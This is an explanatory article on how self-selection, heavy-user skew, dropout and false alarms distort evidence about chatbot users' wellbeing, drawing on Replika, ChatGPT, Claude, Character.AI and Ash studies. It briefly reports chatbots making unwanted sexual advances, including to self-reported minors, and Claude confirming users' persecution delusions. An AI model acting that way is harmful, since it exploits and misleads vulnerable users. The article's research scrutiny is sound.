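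According to the harassment study's abstract, users "frequently experience unsolicited sexual advances", but the 800 reviews can't support the word "frequently". The 0.5% figure doesn't estimate the share of users who had such experiences either, and the true share could well be higher. The filter dropped complaints inside reviews that were positive overall, and human readers checked only the reviews that the language model had flagged. More importantly, many people who receive an unwanted advance probably delete the app without reviewing it. In 79 of the 800 complaints, the chatbot had turned sexual unusually early, when a new user has little reason to stay. The concern that lonely users leave without writing a review applies equally to these users.

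Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that their data may overrepresent negative experiences. Their evidence is strongest for describing what went wrong. In 85 reviews, users described failed safety measures. One user said they had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent sexual advances, but the chatbot made them anyway. In 21 reviews, users said they were minors.

Other researchers have also set out to find only benefits or only harms. *Are AI Companions Real Companions?*, for example, uses Replika reviews to study the "dark side" of companionship. Sorting reviews into good and bad can itself mislead, because many are mixed. *What Users Value and Critique* (2025), a large analysis of reviews of AI-powered apps, kept both praise and criticism when they appeared in the same review, and found 41,499 such reviews.

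### Comparing an app with itself

Reviews are more informative about changes within one app. If an update changes how common a problem is but not how readily people report it, the unknown reporting rates roughly cancel out when reviews from before and after the update are compared. If the share of reviews mentioning the problem then doubled, the problem would have become about twice as common.

Harassment complaints in Replika's reviews, for example, surged around September 2022, when the company enabled its avatars to send selfies. They peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December 2022, when it introduced erotic selfies for male avatars. (The paper's text gives December 2023, apparently an error, since its data end in October 2023.) The peak came just before the news media covered the story, so the coverage can't easily explain it. Reviewers also complained specifically about unwanted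 photos, as one would expect if the new feature was the cause. This is fairly strong evidence that the updates made harassment more common, though nobody knows how many users it affected.

The later fall in complaints is harder to interpret. In early 2023, after Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, the company restricted erotic roleplay, and the share of reviews that complained of harassment dropped sharply. The restriction probably reduced unwanted advances, but some of the users it upset presumably wrote reviews, which would also lower the share. Suppose a month with 1,000 reviews includes 30 harassment complaints, or 3%. If 2,000 angry reviews about the restriction then arrive, the same 30 complaints make up only 1%. Researchers should therefore look at the number of complaints as well as the share, and ideally at the number of active users.

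Comparing reviews over time also requires the mix of users to stay similar. Replika surged in popularity during the COVID-19 pandemic and adopted more advanced language models in 2020. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that the new models contributed to a rise in complaints, but new users with different expectations could have contributed too.

Changes in how an app requests reviews can have the same effect. In *Urgent*, a post on Apple's developer site, the makers of a Czech timetable app reported that a rating prompt had begun to appear far too often, and estimated that it had led to dozens of negative reviews about the prompt itself. Old reviews can also change, because Apple notifies reviewers when a developer replies and lets them revise their reviews. A researcher who downloads reviews years later may not see the original complaints.

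One way to check for such problems is to track complaints that the update shouldn't affect, such as complaints about billing, or the same type of complaint about a rival app. If those rise at the same time, people have probably become more willing to complain in general.

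## Do usage logs avoid the problem?

Surveys and reviews depend on people choosing to report their experiences. Usage logs, which record what people typed and what the chatbot replied, don't depend on that choice, so a company may still have the chats of someone who deleted its app without giving feedback. But people still choose whether and how much to use a chatbot, and researchers can get some logs only if users agree to share them.

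### Conversations are not people

Researchers often study logs by drawing a random sample of conversations. Such a sample represents conversations fairly but not users, because someone who has 30 conversations a week has 30 chances to enter the sample and someone who has one conversation has one chance. The result is heavy-user skew. The formula resembles the one for reporting rates, with the amount of use in place of the willingness to report:

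**A group's share of conversations = (its share of users × its mean use) ÷ (the same product, summed over all groups)**

If 90 people have one conversation a week and 10 people have 30 each, the heavy users make up 10% of the people but produce 300 of the 390 weekly conversations, or 77%.

This matters whenever the two groups behave differently. Suppose the heavy users seek emotional support in 50% of their conversations and the light users in 5%. About 40% of all conversations then involve emotional support, but the average user seeks it in fewer than 10% of theirs. Both numbers are correct. A company needs the first to know what its chatbot has to handle, while the second is the one to use when studying how people use chatbots.

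Researchers who can link conversations to accounts can sample users instead of conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) did both in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, using 2024 logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They drew one sample of about 1,000 random conversations from each day. For the other, they drew about 250 users for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more, and included everything those users wrote over six months. The most active users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks.

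The data largely rule out the possibility that light users are beginners who will come to behave like heavy users. People who went on to use Copilot heavily already differed from other users early on, and individuals changed little. The differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as the changes within individual users' histories. The logs of heavy users are therefore a poor guide to what light users will do later.

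Public collections of logs can be even more lopsided. WildChat, which many researchers use, contains conversations from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their data. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its conversations most resemble those of the most active Copilot users. Its later months also contain many prompts built from identical templates, which appear to come from software. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a group of 300 power users, about 0.01% of WildChat's users, accounts for 2.6% of its conversations.

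Even counting WildChat's users is difficult, because the dataset identifies them only by scrambled internet addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, such as those of offices or schools, along with their 677,000 conversations. Some of those addresses may each have belonged to one very heavy user.

### OpenAI's 0.07% and 0.01%

The difference between counting people and counting messages also matters for two widely quoted figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy).

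The first figure is larger because a person can count after a single worrying message, while their other messages lower the second figure. If one such message is enough, the sevenfold difference means that the average flagged user sends one seventh as many worrying messages as the average user sends messages of any kind. For example, if the average user sends 70 messages a week, the average flagged user sends 10 worrying ones. OpenAI rounded both figures, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 15. The 0.01% therefore doesn't mean that the problem is rarer than the 0.07% suggests. The two figures also don't show whether a few users send most of the worrying messages.

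OpenAI was estimating possible signs of illness, whatever the cause, so neither figure counts people whom ChatGPT made ill. Futurism's *By the Numbers* repeats a calculation by the magazine Wired, which correctly puts 0.07% of 800 million weekly users at about 560,000 people, and suggests that they may be experiencing "AI psychosis". But OpenAI's estimate could include someone who has had schizophrenia since before ChatGPT existed, and it might miss someone who has developed a delusion with ChatGPT's encouragement but describes it calmly.

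Comparisons with other studies can go wrong too. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, found records of chatbot use that worsened psychosis in 0.013% of mental health patients at a US medical centre, and write that this estimate "converges with" OpenAI's figures. But their denominator is patients treated over more than three years, while OpenAI's are ChatGPT users and messages in a week, so the agreement between 0.013% of patients and 0.01% of messages is a coincidence.

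### False alarms when the target is rare

OpenAI relies on a detection system to find these conversations, and even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in one week, and 200 of them show real signs of psychosis or mania. The system catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others:

| | Users | Flagged by the system |
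|---|---|---|
| Real signs of psychosis or mania | 200 | 180 |
| No such signs | 999,800 | 500 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **680** |

The system flags 0.07% of users, the same as OpenAI's figure, but the true share is 0.02%, and nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms. The true share could also be higher than the flagged share. If the system raised no false alarms but caught only half of the real cases, a flagged share of 0.07% would mean a true share of 0.14%.

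OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives in order to catch enough real cases. Its post doesn't give the system's error rates, which would allow a correction:

**True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)**

In the example this is (0.068% − 0.05%) ÷ (90% − 0.05%), or 0.02%. To make this correction, OpenAI would need to know the false-positive rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, so clinicians might have to check tens of thousands of ordinary users.

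False alarms can also make heavy use look dangerous. Suppose a system wrongly flags one message in 100,000 as a sign of crisis. Someone who sends 10 messages a week has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each week, and someone who sends 1,000 has a chance of about one in 100. Heavy users would appear about a hundred times as likely to be in crisis even if nobody was.

### A weekly share is not an annual risk

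The 0.07% describes a single week. If the same people show signs every week, the share over a year is also 0.07%. If the signs last a week and affect different people each time, the share over 52 weeks is 3.6%. Both limits assume that the same people use ChatGPT all year, but many come and go. People in crisis may use it in more weeks than others do, which would make them more likely to be counted in any given week. "Risk" also suggests new cases, but the weekly figure can include someone who has been ill for ten years.

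OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. It warns that some people fall into more than one category, so it doesn't make sense to add up its percentages.

Multiplying the old percentage by newer user numbers is also risky. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at over 900 million but gives no new estimate of how many show such signs. If the share were still 0.07%, they would number over 630,000, but OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

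### Emotional use among heavy voice users

If only a few people use a chatbot in a way that worries researchers, a random sample of users will contain hardly any of them. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) therefore sought out heavy users. The study, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Anyone among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on any day joined a group of "power users" and stayed in it for the rest of the study. A random sample of the feature's users served as a control group.

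Automated classifiers then searched more than three million conversations for affective cues, such as a user expressing affection or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name. No human read the conversations. Every classifier detected cues more often among power users, and some, including the one for pet names, detected them more than twice as often.

Emotional use was also very uneven among the power users, who were extremely heavy users of a voice feature. Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 of them who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, the majority of these people triggered the classifier rarely or never, for example in under 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed regular emotional use, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. This top tenth is a tiny and unusual part of ChatGPT's users (over 400 million a week at the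 time), so we cannot use the finding to estimate what share of all users is emotionally involved.

Phang and colleagues also surveyed both groups through a pop-up and received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. The two groups' answers differed only slightly. Power users were a little more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but this was a minority view in both groups. The logs showed clearer differences, which may be because they measured different things from the survey or because of selection in who responded. Answering was voluntary, and the pop-up appeared only on the website. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the most devoted voice users may never have seen the survey.

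The study also followed power users over time. For most of them, the share of conversations with affective cues stayed level or fell, while for a small group it rose. This result covers only people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the more active half, so it leaves out anyone who used voice intensively for a week and quit. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people qualified as power users on an unusually busy day. If that day was also unusually emotional, a smaller share of their later conversations would tend to contain affective cues even if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

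Logs of voice conversations can mislead about cause and effect. In an earlier batch of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers for affective cues fired 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text. But when the researchers randomly assigned 981 people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more affective cues. They conclude that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

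### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic's researchers have used logs to look for a different kind of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In another, it wrote romantic messages, which users appeared to send word for word.

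Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, because it counts conversations rather than people and concerns how Claude responded rather than whether the user seemed ill. The category includes made-up information as well as the confirmation of delusions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. The number of people could be much smaller, because a person who keeps returning to the same delusion may account for dozens of these conversations.

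The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind. For relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8%. If programmers doubled their use of Claude, the overall rate would fall even though conversations on other topics would be no safer.

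Actual harm is harder to see in a log than potential harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that they had acted in ways that weren't true to their values. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because they analysed each conversation on its own. If someone sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it a week later, the regret shows up only if the person returns to the same conversation to say so.

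Users seemed to like many of the troubling conversations. Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and also in those where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, which suggests they hadn't noticed it was false. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values. This is to be expected, because researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret.

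The ratings reintroduce self-selection, however, because users choose whether to give one. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied whether Claude agrees with everything they say or challenges them, and 5% of dissatisfied users give a thumbs down in either case. If 3% of satisfied users give a thumbs up when Claude agrees with them, but only 1% do when it challenges them, 84% of ratings will be positive when Claude agrees and 64% when it challenges. The gap would reflect how often satisfied users give ratings, since equally many are satisfied in both cases. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across different subjects, so the popularity of particular topics can't explain it, but that check doesn't rule out differences in who rates.

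The same problem affects trends. Disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025, especially from about June. Sharma and colleagues note that as Claude improves, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about basic failures. Disempowering conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings even if their number stayed the same. Similarly, angry reviews about erotic roleplay may have shrunk the share of harassment complaints about Replika. The researchers also consider other explanations, including new models and users growing more willing to reveal their problems, and don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

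### Who hands over their chats?

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs, so they often ask users to donate their own. Donated logs can come with a survey of the donor's mood and circumstances, which companies usually lack, but users choose whether to donate, so self-selection returns. *Bowling with ChatGPT* also required donors to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded anyone who had only tried ChatGPT briefly.

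In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) describe in unusual detail who donates their chats. They surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its chatbots. Participants earned $4 for completing the survey and another $20 for donating their chats, which required installing a browser extension. In total, 237 people (21%) donated 464,687 messages.

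Because everyone had answered the survey, the researchers could compare donors with people who kept their chats private. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* reports a model that predicts donation from several traits at once:

| Trait | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure (how long the person has used Character.AI) | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 1.28 |
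| Self-disclosure to chatbots | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.57 | 1.46 |
| Intensity of use | −0.57 | −0.75 to −0.38 | 0.57 |
| Well-being | −0.19 | −0.32 to −0.07 | 0.83 |
| Being single | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.72 | 1.49 |

With the other traits in the model held equal, donors had used Character.AI for longer, told chatbots more about themselves and felt worse than non-donors. They also used Character.AI less intensively, although one might expect the opposite of volunteers. The intensity scale covers emotional connection and daily habits as well as time spent. The coefficient and the table's caption in the supplement both show lower intensity among donors, so the sentence below the table that reports higher intensity is apparently a slip.

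These differences could affect the study's conclusions. In the full survey, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27), but in the model based on donated chats, the association was not statistically significant (−0.08). The makeup of the donor group may be part of the reason, although the donor sample was also much smaller and the two models measured companionship differently. The researchers used a Heckman selection model to try to adjust for who donated. The study's main finding, that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, appeared in both kinds of data.

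The content of the chats needs similar caution. Only 12% of survey respondents named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 80% of the donated sessions involved emotional and social support, and 68% involved romantic or intimate roleplay. Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship is more common than people's stated motives suggest. They may well be right, since 51% of respondents used terms such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. But the session percentages come from people who were unusually open with chatbots and who chose which conversations to share. Some may have held back their most embarrassing chats, and others may have picked the ones that meant most to them, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

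### What happens outside the log

Even a complete log covers only what happens on one platform. Phang and colleagues found some people whose conversations became more emotional over time, but they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or an event in those people's lives, such as a divorce, had caused the change. A user who chats every night may be neglecting friends or may have no friends, and the log looks much the same in both cases unless the user mentions it.

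People also use more than one chatbot. Someone who writes spreadsheet formulas with ChatGPT and confides in Replika will look like a purely practical user in OpenAI's data. This also makes safety measures harder to judge. If ChatGPT starts to challenge delusions and some users discuss them with a more agreeable chatbot instead, OpenAI's figures will improve even if those users get no better.

People who stop using a chatbot are the hardest to learn about. Their old conversations may still be stored, but the log doesn't record why they stopped. A lonely user may have found a partner, grown bored, switched to a competitor or gone into hospital. A company could contact a random sample of people with inactive accounts, though those who are doing worst may be the least likely to reply.

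## What happens to the evidence when people quit?

Survivorship bias can make a chatbot look better than it is if the people it doesn't help quit, because those who remain will mostly be satisfied. It can also make the chatbot look worse than it is, if people quit because they have recovered and most of those who remain still feel bad.

Imagine 1,000 people who start using a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. Over the next month, life satisfaction rises by two points for half of them and falls by two points for the other half, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A second survey then gives these results:

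| Who answers the second survey | Improved by 2 points | Worsened by 2 points | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 50% of those who improved, 30% of those who worsened | 250 | 150 | +0.5 |
| 30% of those who improved, 50% of those who worsened | 150 | 250 | −0.5 |

### Why people leave

Some people leave because the product disappoints them, and others because they need it less. In interviews with 16 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) found that some drew back out of disappointment. One man was upset after arguing with his mother but didn't bother to tell his companion, because the companion kept losing track of their conversations. Others relied on their companions less once they had finished their exams or become more socially active. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) describes a participant who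 used a therapeutic chat daily for six months to analyse social interactions and then no longer needed it.

Teenagers' posts in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) show the same mixture. One teenager quit Character.AI after getting a boyfriend. Another quit after realising they had spent a whole summer talking to AI, and some left because they found it too censored. A survey of current users would miss the success, the harm and the complaint about the product.

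It is hard to say whether people quit more often after getting better or after failing to improve. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people whose depression did not improve stopped filling in questionnaires sooner than people who got better, so the available answers overstated improvement. But *Self-Guided Smartphone App (Vimbo) for the Reduction of Symptoms of Depression*, a small South African pilot, suggests that most people who stopped late in the study had already recovered. Many reasons for quitting are more mundane. In *Selective Prevention of Depression in Workers Using a Smartphone App*, the most common were lack of time (22% of those who gave feedback) and loss of interest (13%).

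### How many people last a month?

Most people who try a mental health app soon stop opening it. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) examined 93 Android apps with data from August 2017 to July 2018. For the median app, 3.9% of the people who installed and opened it came back on day 15, and 3.3% on day 30.

These figures are old and mostly describe meditation guides, mood trackers and similar tools rather than modern chatbots. They also count only people who opened the app on that day. If everyone who still used an app opened it once a week, a daily figure of 3.3% would mean 23% were still using it.

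Chatbots also lose many of their users early. *A Mental Health and Well-Being Chatbot* analysed the logs of the chatbot ChatPal and found that 63% of users used it on only one day. *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026) classified 52% of users of the chatbot Ash as early dropouts. People who volunteer for a study tend to stay longer. In *Adherence and Engagement With a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Conversational Agent*, 70% of 49 volunteers with chronic pain were still using the chatbot Wysa after 30 days.

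The surveys of Replika, Character.AI and other companion users described earlier all required at least a month of use, so they excluded everyone who quit sooner. Dropping this rule would not fully solve the problem, because a survey of current users over-represents people who stay a long time. Suppose 100 people join every month, and 90 of them stay for one month and 10 for two years. At any moment the chatbot has 90 short-term users and 240 long-term ones. The long-term users are 10% of the people who join but 73% of current users, and a one-month rule would leave only them in the survey.

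### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions*, published in September 2026, went back to Character.AI users after about a year and kept those who had quit in its main analysis. As mentioned earlier, 439 of the original 1,182 people (37.1%) answered again, and 108 of these had stopped. (The paper describes them both as having left Character.AI and as no longer using chatbots, so some may have switched to another product.)

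About 700 of the 743 people who didn't answer had no chance to, because they were no longer active on Prolific, the online service through which the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had used Character.AI less intensively at the start, had lower well-being and were more often single than the rest, even though people can leave Prolific for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The people who donated their chats to the same research team had a similar profile.

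This makes simple before-and-after averages misleading. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second. But the first average covers all 1,182 people, while the second covers only the 439 who returned, and they had lower well-being to begin with. Some of the drop would have appeared even if nobody's life satisfaction had changed.

Of the people who returned, 75% were still users, and heavier users were more likely to continue (odds ratio 1.95). From that 75% baseline, someone one step higher on the intensity scale (presumably one standard deviation) would have about an 86% chance of continuing, and someone one step lower about 61%. Using chatbots mainly for companionship, or confiding in them more, did not clearly predict who stayed. The analysis of continued use did not include well-being, so it doesn't show whether happy or unhappy people were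 more likely to quit.

The researchers also asked whether early use predicted later well-being. They found no statistically significant direct association after accounting for initial well-being and current use. For intensity of use, the coefficient was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06).

They did find small indirect associations. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to still be doing so a year later (a coefficient of 0.42), and people who used it intensively a year later had slightly lower well-being (−0.08). Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of −0.03. It was −0.02 for self-disclosure and for companionship described in people's own words. For companionship measured by multiple choice, it was −0.01 and not statistically significant.

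An indirect association of −0.03 means that people one standard deviation above average in early use would later be 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being. Even this may not be an effect of Character.AI. Later use and later well-being come from the same survey, so feeling worse may have led people to keep using Character.AI. The paper also found that heavier users spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. That may not be an effect of Character.AI either, because lonely people might both see others less and chat more.

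When the researchers left out the 108 people who quit, the indirect association changed from −0.03 to −0.06 for intensity and from −0.02 to −0.06 for self-disclosure. A study that had followed only continuing users would have made Character.AI look worse. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers' overall conclusions stayed the same.

The team's earlier survey, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, found that more intensive users felt better. It included only current users, so it may have missed people who had quit after heavy use made them miserable. But the follow-up also accounted for how people felt a year earlier, and that adjustment alone could explain why the two results differ.

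### Four weeks with Ash

Companies often publish simpler studies that measure how users feel when they start and again some weeks later. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study of 1,284 new users of Ash. Three of the four authors list Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, as an affiliation, and the fourth discloses funding or compensation from it. The app offered users an optional questionnaire every two weeks, and the study included only people who completed it at the start and in week 4.

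| Measure | Start | Week 4 | Change in standard deviations (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 4.96 | 5.46 | 0.20 |
| Relationship satisfaction (1–9) | 4.50 | 5.03 | 0.25 |
| Sleep quality (0–10) | 4.38 | 5.02 | 0.26 |
| Days out of the house in the past week | 4.83 | 5.10 | 0.14 |
| Belief in having special abilities (1–4) | 2.19 | 2.18 | −0.02 |

The improvements are small, but with this many people they are very unlikely to be random noise. Ash may have caused them. The study had no comparison group, though, so the same numbers could also come from natural recovery, regression to the mean or people dropping out.

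Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Mood and sleep vary from week to week, and people are more likely to look for help in a bad week. Their next score will then tend to be higher, even if their lives are no better in the long run. If people start using Ash because they feel worse than usual, a standard formula gives the expected size of this rebound:

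**Expected later score = usual average + correlation × (starting score − usual average)**

In the Ash study, the correlation between life satisfaction at the start and in week 4 was about 0.53. If the users' usual average was 6.0, regression to the mean alone would raise their average from 4.96 at the start to 6.0 + 0.53 × (4.96 − 6.0), or 5.45, in week 4. That is almost exactly the 5.46 that the study found. If their usual average was 5.0, regression to the mean would explain practically none of the improvement. We don't know which is closer to the truth, because nobody measured these users' life satisfaction before they downloaded Ash.

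People dropping out could have a similar effect. The study compares the same people at both times, so it avoids the problem with the Character.AI averages, but it is still biased if people who felt better were more likely to answer again. In the example at the start of this section, this bias alone made a useless chatbot appear to raise life satisfaction by 0.5 points, the same rise as in the Ash study. Van Swearingen and colleagues don't report how many people answered only the first questionnaire, so we can't tell how large this bias could have been.

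Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge all three problems, and note that people may leave because they feel especially bad or good. They compare their participants with a random sample of 1,000 Ash users. The median participant used Ash on 19 of the first 28 days, compared with 11 in the random sample. But that sample included only people who used Ash in their fourth week, so it also excludes early quitters. The gap between the participants and all new users is probably larger.

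The same caution applies to the finding about harm. The question about special abilities was meant to detect grandiosity, an inflated view of oneself that some researchers fear chatbots may encourage. The average answer didn't change, but a user who became convinced of having a unique mission might have stopped answering questionnaires. The unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that Ash is safe, just as the other rows are weak evidence that it works.

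People who used Ash on more days improved slightly more, and Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that encouraging regular use may help. Wolfe and colleagues found a similar pattern in depression scores that a language model estimated from users' conversations. Scores fell by 0.54 standard deviations among the heaviest users and by 0.13 among early dropouts. Regular use may well help people, but people may also keep using Ash because they are getting better, which would produce the same pattern.

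Some researchers without a comparison group compare their results with earlier research instead. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, report that depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations over ten weeks among 299 Ash users. They argue that this improvement exceeds what earlier research found without treatment, including a spontaneous remission rate of 12.5% for depressive symptoms. But participants needed a high depression or anxiety score to enter the study, which makes regression to the mean likely, and they had to answer at least one follow-up. The comparison is fair only if people joined and dropped out of the earlier studies in much the same way.

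### How far off could the answer be?

The simplest way to deal with missing people is to calculate the result twice, assuming first that none of them were worse off and then that all of them were. Suppose that 30% of the Character.AI users who returned were worse off than a year earlier (the study gives no such figure). Returning users were 37.1% of the original group, so those who were worse off would make up 30% of 37.1%, or 11%, of that group. That would be the true share if none of the missing people were worse off. If all of them were, the share would be 11% plus the missing 62.9%, or 74%.

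Statisticians call these worst-case bounds. The distance between them always equals the missing share, so a survey of a million people with the same return rate would also give 11% to 74%. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the missing people:

| Assumption about the missing people | Share of the original group who are worse off |
|---|---|
| None | 11% to 74% |
| They are between half and twice as likely to be worse off as those who returned | 21% to 49% |
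| People who left Prolific are like those who stayed on it, but the other 40 or so could be anyone | 28% to 36% |
| They are all like those who returned | 30% |

Many studies implicitly make the last assumption by reporting results only for the people who answered. *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App*, for instance, reports significant improvement among users who completed the questionnaires again, but only 787 of 3,237 did.

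The assumption about Prolific narrows the range a great deal, and it isn't absurd. But the people who returned differed in intensity of use and well-being from those who didn't, and nearly all of those who didn't return had left Prolific, so leaving was probably not random.

### Giving some answers more weight

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for measured differences between people who return and people who don't. Researchers estimate each person's chance of returning and divide one by that chance to get a weight. Someone who returns after having an estimated 20% chance of doing so counts as five people, representing themselves and four similar people who didn't return.

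Suppose a study starts with 600 heavy users, of whom 40% end up worse off, and 400 light users, of whom 10% do. Overall, 28% are worse off. If only 20% of the heavy users and 60% of the light users answer the follow-up, 72 of the 360 respondents are worse off, or 20%. Weighting each heavy user who responds by 5 and each light user who responds by 1.67 brings the estimate back to 28%.

Weighting works here because heavy users who returned were just like heavy users who didn't. Now suppose worse-off heavy users are less likely to return, so only 24 of them do, along with 96 other heavy users. The unweighted share is then 13%, and weighting raises it only to 16%. Weighting by use can't correct for people staying away because they feel worse.

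Weighting also becomes unreliable when some people have a very small chance of returning. A person with a 1% chance who returns would count as 100 people, so one unusual answer could change the result. If a group has no chance of being in the data, there is nobody to weight. This is the case for people who quit Character.AI in their first month, because the original survey excluded them.

### Correcting for what nobody measured

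*Living with AI Companions* uses a Heckman selection model, named after the economist James Heckman, which tries to correct for unmeasured differences as well. It consists of two equations:

**A person returns if: (measured traits, weighted by their influence on returning) + u > 0**

**Average outcome among people who return = (measured traits, weighted by their influence on the outcome) + r × s × λ**

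Here u stands for everything unmeasured that makes a person more likely to return, such as conscientiousness or free time. The selection correlation, r, is the correlation between u and the unmeasured influences on the outcome, and s is the standard deviation of those influences. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is the average of u among people who returned and have the same measured traits.

λ is large for people who returned against the odds. Someone who had an 80% chance of returning didn't need any special reason to do so, and λ is 0.35. Someone who had a 20% chance and still returned probably had strong unmeasured reasons, and λ is 1.40. If people with a high λ also use chatbots more than their measured traits would predict, this suggests that the unmeasured reasons for returning are linked to heavier use. The researchers can then estimate what they would have found if everyone had returned.

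The model assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. To be reliable, it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but has no separate connection to the outcome. Otherwise it is hard to distinguish the effect of λ from the effects of the measured traits. In the Character.AI study, the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific could serve as this variable. It strongly predicted who returned, and the outcome equations did not include it. But the data can't rule out a separate connection to the outcome. People who do many Prolific tasks may be short of money or stuck at home, and either could affect their well-being and how much they chat.

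The selection correlations were 0.29 for later intensity of use, 0.37 for companionship and 0.31 for self-disclosure. All are positive, so without a correction, data from the people who returned would overstate how much the original group still used chatbots. The estimates seem fragile, though, because the companionship correlation fell to 0.08 when the researchers measured companionship from people's own descriptions instead.

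For well-being, the researchers added λ to their models as an extra variable, and its coefficients were close to zero. This is mildly reassuring because it gives no sign that unmeasured reasons for returning distorted the results. But this check is only as trustworthy as the model's assumptions, and like weighting, it can't account for people who quit before the first survey.

### Finding the missing people

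Researchers can also estimate missing answers from what people write. Tieleman and colleagues, who work for Slingshot AI, trained a language model to predict users' scores on a standard depression questionnaire from their first week of conversations with Ash. Its predictions were off by about 4 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 27. They were least accurate for people with minimal symptoms, whose scores the model usually overestimated, so its predictions might not show that someone had recovered. This method can help with users who keep chatting but skip questionnaires, but it can't show how people feel after they leave, because they no longer write anything.

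It would be more informative to track down some of the people who left. If researchers picked 100 of the 743 missing Character.AI users at random and all of them answered, they could estimate the figure for the whole original group with a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points, instead of only placing it between 11% and 74%. If only 50 of the 100 answered, the worst-case bounds would still be about 31 points apart, so it is better to pursue a few people persistently than to send everyone another email. The Character.AI researchers could hardly have done this, because they had followed Prolific's rules and collected no identifying information, so they had no way to reach people who were no longer on Prolific.

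## What can case reports of AI-related delusion establish?

The studies so far began with chatbot users and asked how they fared. A case report begins with someone who has already fallen ill and looks back for a reason. Much of the public evidence on AI-related delusion, meaning a delusion that appears or worsens during chatbot use, takes this form. (Many sources say "AI psychosis". Neither term shows that the chatbot was the cause.)

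### How an episode becomes a case

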